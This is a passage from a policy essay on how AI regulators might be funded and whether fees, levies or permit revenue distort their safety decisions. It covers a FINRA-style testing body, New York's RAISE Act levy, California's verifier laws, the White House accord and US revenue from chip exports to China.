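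One reader of the proposal objected to the comparison with carbon taxes, because a thousand motorists do roughly a thousand times the harm of one. The harm from training AI probably isn't proportional in this way. If one model in a hundred is dangerous, a tax on all hundred will raise a lot of money and may still fail to stop the dangerous one.

### A licensing agency without a stated budget

In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate that the government should consider licensing or registering AI models above a certain level of capability. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published an outline for an independent body that would license advanced models. The outline included conflict-of-interest rules for staff but no plan for funding the body.

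Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called in June 2026 for a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes the proposed agency as an FAA for AI that could, from its first day, stop a release. The FAA is funded mainly by taxes, such as those on airline tickets, but an AI agency could have the same powers and be funded differently.

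The nearest AI equivalent to a ticket tax may be a "token tax", which Bornstein and Bedi mention as an idea from other researchers. It would tax the text and other output that companies sell to users. An agency funded this way would lose very little by refusing one new model, but its revenue would grow with AI use.

Registration avoids some of the problem because the agency doesn't sell approvals. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes a plan under which developers would have to register their most advanced models and disclose their size, training data, test results and known risks. Developers wouldn't have to meet a safety standard before registering. Businesses that bought AI services would have to check that the model was registered, so the government could quickly halt a dangerous model by suspending its registration. A registry that charged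 an annual fee per model would still lose money when it suspended one, but it wouldn't if it collected a levy with a fixed total instead.

### A FINRA for AI

Hassabis modelled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The proposed body would set the thresholds for what counts as a frontier model and test those models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. At first, developers would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. If the tests worked well, passing them could become a condition of selling a model in the United States.

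He writes that the funding would have to be large enough to attract top technical staff and pay for computing, and would "likely mostly come from industry". He doesn't say whether developers would pay per test, per approved model or by an annual levy. A fee per approved model would reward the body for passing models, as an issuance fee would.

FINRA's own funding is a partial answer. It charges firms according to their revenue, trading and number of registered staff, with smaller fees for particular applications. In 2024 it collected $958.8 million in regulatory revenue from member firms, out of $1.62 billion in operating revenue, according to Tech Trenches' *We Pay You to Slow Us Down*, a critical essay in a personal newsletter. FINRA keeps fines separate and doesn't consider them when setting staff pay. That is a sensible safeguard against excessive punishment, but FINRA's fees still give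 it an interest in the industry's growth.

That interest could matter more in AI than in brokerage. Hassabis would let the body coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger was serious enough, while FINRA doesn't have the job of holding back the whole brokerage industry. Suppose the body charged the developers 0.1 percent of their annual revenue, and that revenue was about to grow from $200 billion to $400 billion. A slowdown that kept it to $300 billion would cost the body $100 million a year.

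The body would be weakest in its voluntary phase, when a developer that disliked its test results could stop submitting models and perhaps stop paying. The body could withhold little in response except prestige. Developers would have much less leverage once they needed a pass to reach American customers. But the plan has the body design its first tests in consultation with the developers and build its own secret tests only "eventually", so habits and tests from the voluntary phase could remain after a pass is required.

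Tech Trenches proposes funding the body with public money, using independent tests from the first day, and writing the rules for changing the thresholds into law. The essay cites Andrew Tuch, a law professor who read every FINRA disciplinary case from 2008 to 2013 and found 18 sanctioned investment bankers, none of them sanctioned for advising on a public merger or a registered share offering. That is surprisingly few for such a large business, but it doesn't show that funding was the reason, since the SEC and the courts also deal with misconduct in mergers, and FINRA may have concentrated on brokers who sell to the public.

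The proposal says the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use. It does not specify that independent experts would hold a majority, although TechCentral reported that they would.

Hassabis published the plan in July 2026 and told Axios that he wanted the body running by the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI responded favourably within a day or so. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the SEC would oversee the body, because no other federal agency has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to this kind of industry body. Congress wrote that authority for the securities business, so making AI tests compulsory would probably require a new law. That law could fix the total levy and remove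 the body's financial stake in its decisions without using taxpayers' money.

### New York bills developers for the office's costs

New York has chosen a levy. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final RAISE Act amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendments create an AI office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which already funds itself by charging the banks and insurers it regulates.

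A large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay its share of the office's costs before it can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. It must renew the statement at least every two years. Under the New York State Senate's text, the department divides the office's operating expenses, including indirect costs, among large developers in "pro rata shares".

The law gives no formula for those shares. If the office cost $12 million a year and covered six developers, equal shares would be $2 million each. If the department split the cost in proportion to revenue, a developer with half the group's revenue would pay $6 million. In either case the department recovers only its costs, so it gains nothing when another developer joins.

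The filing isn't a safety approval, so the office doesn't make a safety decision that the levy could distort. It receives reports of serious incidents and confidential summaries of risks from models that companies use internally, and it can write rules that require more disclosure. If legislators later gave it power to refuse a model, they could keep the levy without rewarding the office for approvals.

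The law puts no fixed limit on the costs the department may recover, and companies will probably complain if those costs grow. The penalties for not paying are small. A developer that fails to file owes $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, and the department can also charge it the missing assessment. For more serious violations, such as failing to report an incident, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The penalty section doesn't direct any of this money to the AI office.

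### California's verifiers and the White House accord

California has taken a different approach by setting standards for private bodies that examine AI systems. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a system for selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations" by January 2028, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, CIO Dive reported.

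The two laws could create conflicts of interest, because a verifier might want to please the developer that hires it, and the state might want to approve more verifiers if they pay fees. An earlier version of SB 813 would have let a new commission charge applicants and approved verifiers to cover its costs. The official summary of the final version does not mention this power, although GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) still describes it.

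The summary of the final law also doesn't mention who chooses a verifier or pays for its work. If developers do both, the state will depend heavily on its independence standards, and similar standards didn't keep Gujarat's pollution auditors honest.

An early version of SB 813 would have made a certificate valuable to developers in court. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. This would have made a lenient verifier very valuable to developers. The final summary contains no such protection, which reduces the pressure on verifiers to be lenient but also gives developers less reason to use a verifier.

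The White House accord of 29 September 2026 also relies on auditors. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary agreement that calls for each company to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce it in court. If each company hires its own auditor, as listed companies do for their accounts, the auditor will depend on the company's goodwill. A separate body could instead assign the auditors and pay them from a common fund, without changing what they examine.

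### Washington's share of chip sales to China

The closest current case of a government earning money from AI permits involves the chips used to train and run AI models. American companies need a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security to export the most powerful ones to China. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from licensed sales of the H20 and MI308 chips, in effect a royalty on an export permit.

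US law made the arrangement hard to carry out. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids any fee in connection with an export licence application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Nvidia told investors later that month that the government hadn't published a regulation to put the payment into effect.

The government then used an import tariff. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of a stronger Nvidia chip, the H200, in return for 25 percent of the proceeds. In January 2026 the bureau began considering licences for such chips case by case, and Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips under a national security trade law. The H200 is made in Taiwan, but the new licensing rule required testing in the United States before export to China, so the chips would have to enter the country and incur the tariff.

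The tariff goes to the Treasury, and Congress funds the bureau separately. If the bureau licensed a $1 billion shipment, the Treasury would collect about $250 million and the bureau would get none of it. This protects the licensing staff's budget, but the president influences both the tariff and the bureau's policy. The separation therefore resembles the one between the offshore drilling agency and the Treasury.

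The January rule also caps shipments of a chip to Chinese customers at half the amount sold to customers in the United States. The cap rises automatically when American sales grow, so officials can allow more exports without deciding to raise it.

No public evidence shows that revenue caused the approvals. In July 2025, the government told Nvidia that it would grant licences for the H20, weeks before the 15 percent share became public. Nvidia had lobbied for the sales, and officials argued that it was better for Chinese companies to depend on American chips than to develop their own. The United States was also negotiating with China over trade and rare minerals. The government and Nvidia could have discussed payment privately before July, so the order of events doesn't rule out a revenue motive, but the other explanations are at least as strong.

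The sums also appear to have been small. Nvidia reported about $50 million in H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025, and 15 percent of that is $7.5 million. China's government discouraged companies from buying the chips. In February 2026 Nvidia said it had earned no revenue yet from H200 sales to China. In August it forecast revenue of $108 billion for the following quarter, assuming none from data-centre chip sales in China, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars* (2026). If sales recovered to $10 billion a year, the Treasury could expect about $2.5 billion, and officials would have more to lose by tightening the rules.

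### How AI differs from the older cases

FINRA divides its costs among more than 3,000 firms, but only a handful of companies train the most advanced models. An AI agency would therefore depend on a few payers from the start. The problem would be worse if the agency licensed training but not sales, because companies could then train abroad and still sell to American customers.

Permit revenue could also grow quickly. Tech Trenches reports that the four largest data-centre companies planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, much of it for AI. A permit charge equal to 1 percent of that would raise $7.25 billion, more than seven times the NRC's annual budget. A treasury might ignore the first few million dollars from a permit scheme and still come to rely on the revenue within a few years.

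A fixed cap on computing would become less strict over time, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing. Carbon markets don't have this problem, since a tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage whichever company emits it. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the efficiency of the main stage of training roughly triples every year, according to Tech Trenches. At that rate, a cap left unchanged for two years would allow training nine times as effective. To hold the effect steady, a regulator would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year, far faster than the European carbon cap falls. Officials who depended on permit income would find it much easier to leave the cap unchanged, and they could truthfully say that they hadn't raised it.

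It is also hard to tell whether the cap is set at the right level. Christoph acknowledges that "compute is not harm". A regulator can count chips and electricity, but a small training run may produce a more dangerous model than a large one. As with nuclear power, years without a disaster would prove little about the scheme's safety.

### Influence before there is an agency to pay

Experts on AI policy have worried more about other routes of influence. In Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews, agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider, came up most often, in 15. Direct advocacy came up in 13, industry influence over academic research in 10, and control of information in 9.

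The FINRA-style proposal shows how agenda-setting can work without bad faith. TechCentral reported that Hassabis spent months briefing the Trump administration, European officials and other company heads before he published it. Governments then began discussing a body whose funding and first tests would come largely from the industry. Hassabis may be right that the industry has the money and knowledge such a body needs. But a public agency funded by a fixed levy was already getting less attention before anyone could be paid for a permit.

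An agency that earns nothing from approvals can still lack the information it needs to make safety decisions, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX. Hadfield argues that governments know little about advanced models beyond what companies choose to disclose. Compulsory disclosure and independent testing would help, but changing the fee structure wouldn't.

No American agency was charging developers for AI permits when the experts described how companies influenced policy, so the interviews can't show that fees matter less than lobbying or information. The experts did want AI research and policy work to have funding that doesn't depend on the industry, as well as more technical expertise inside government.
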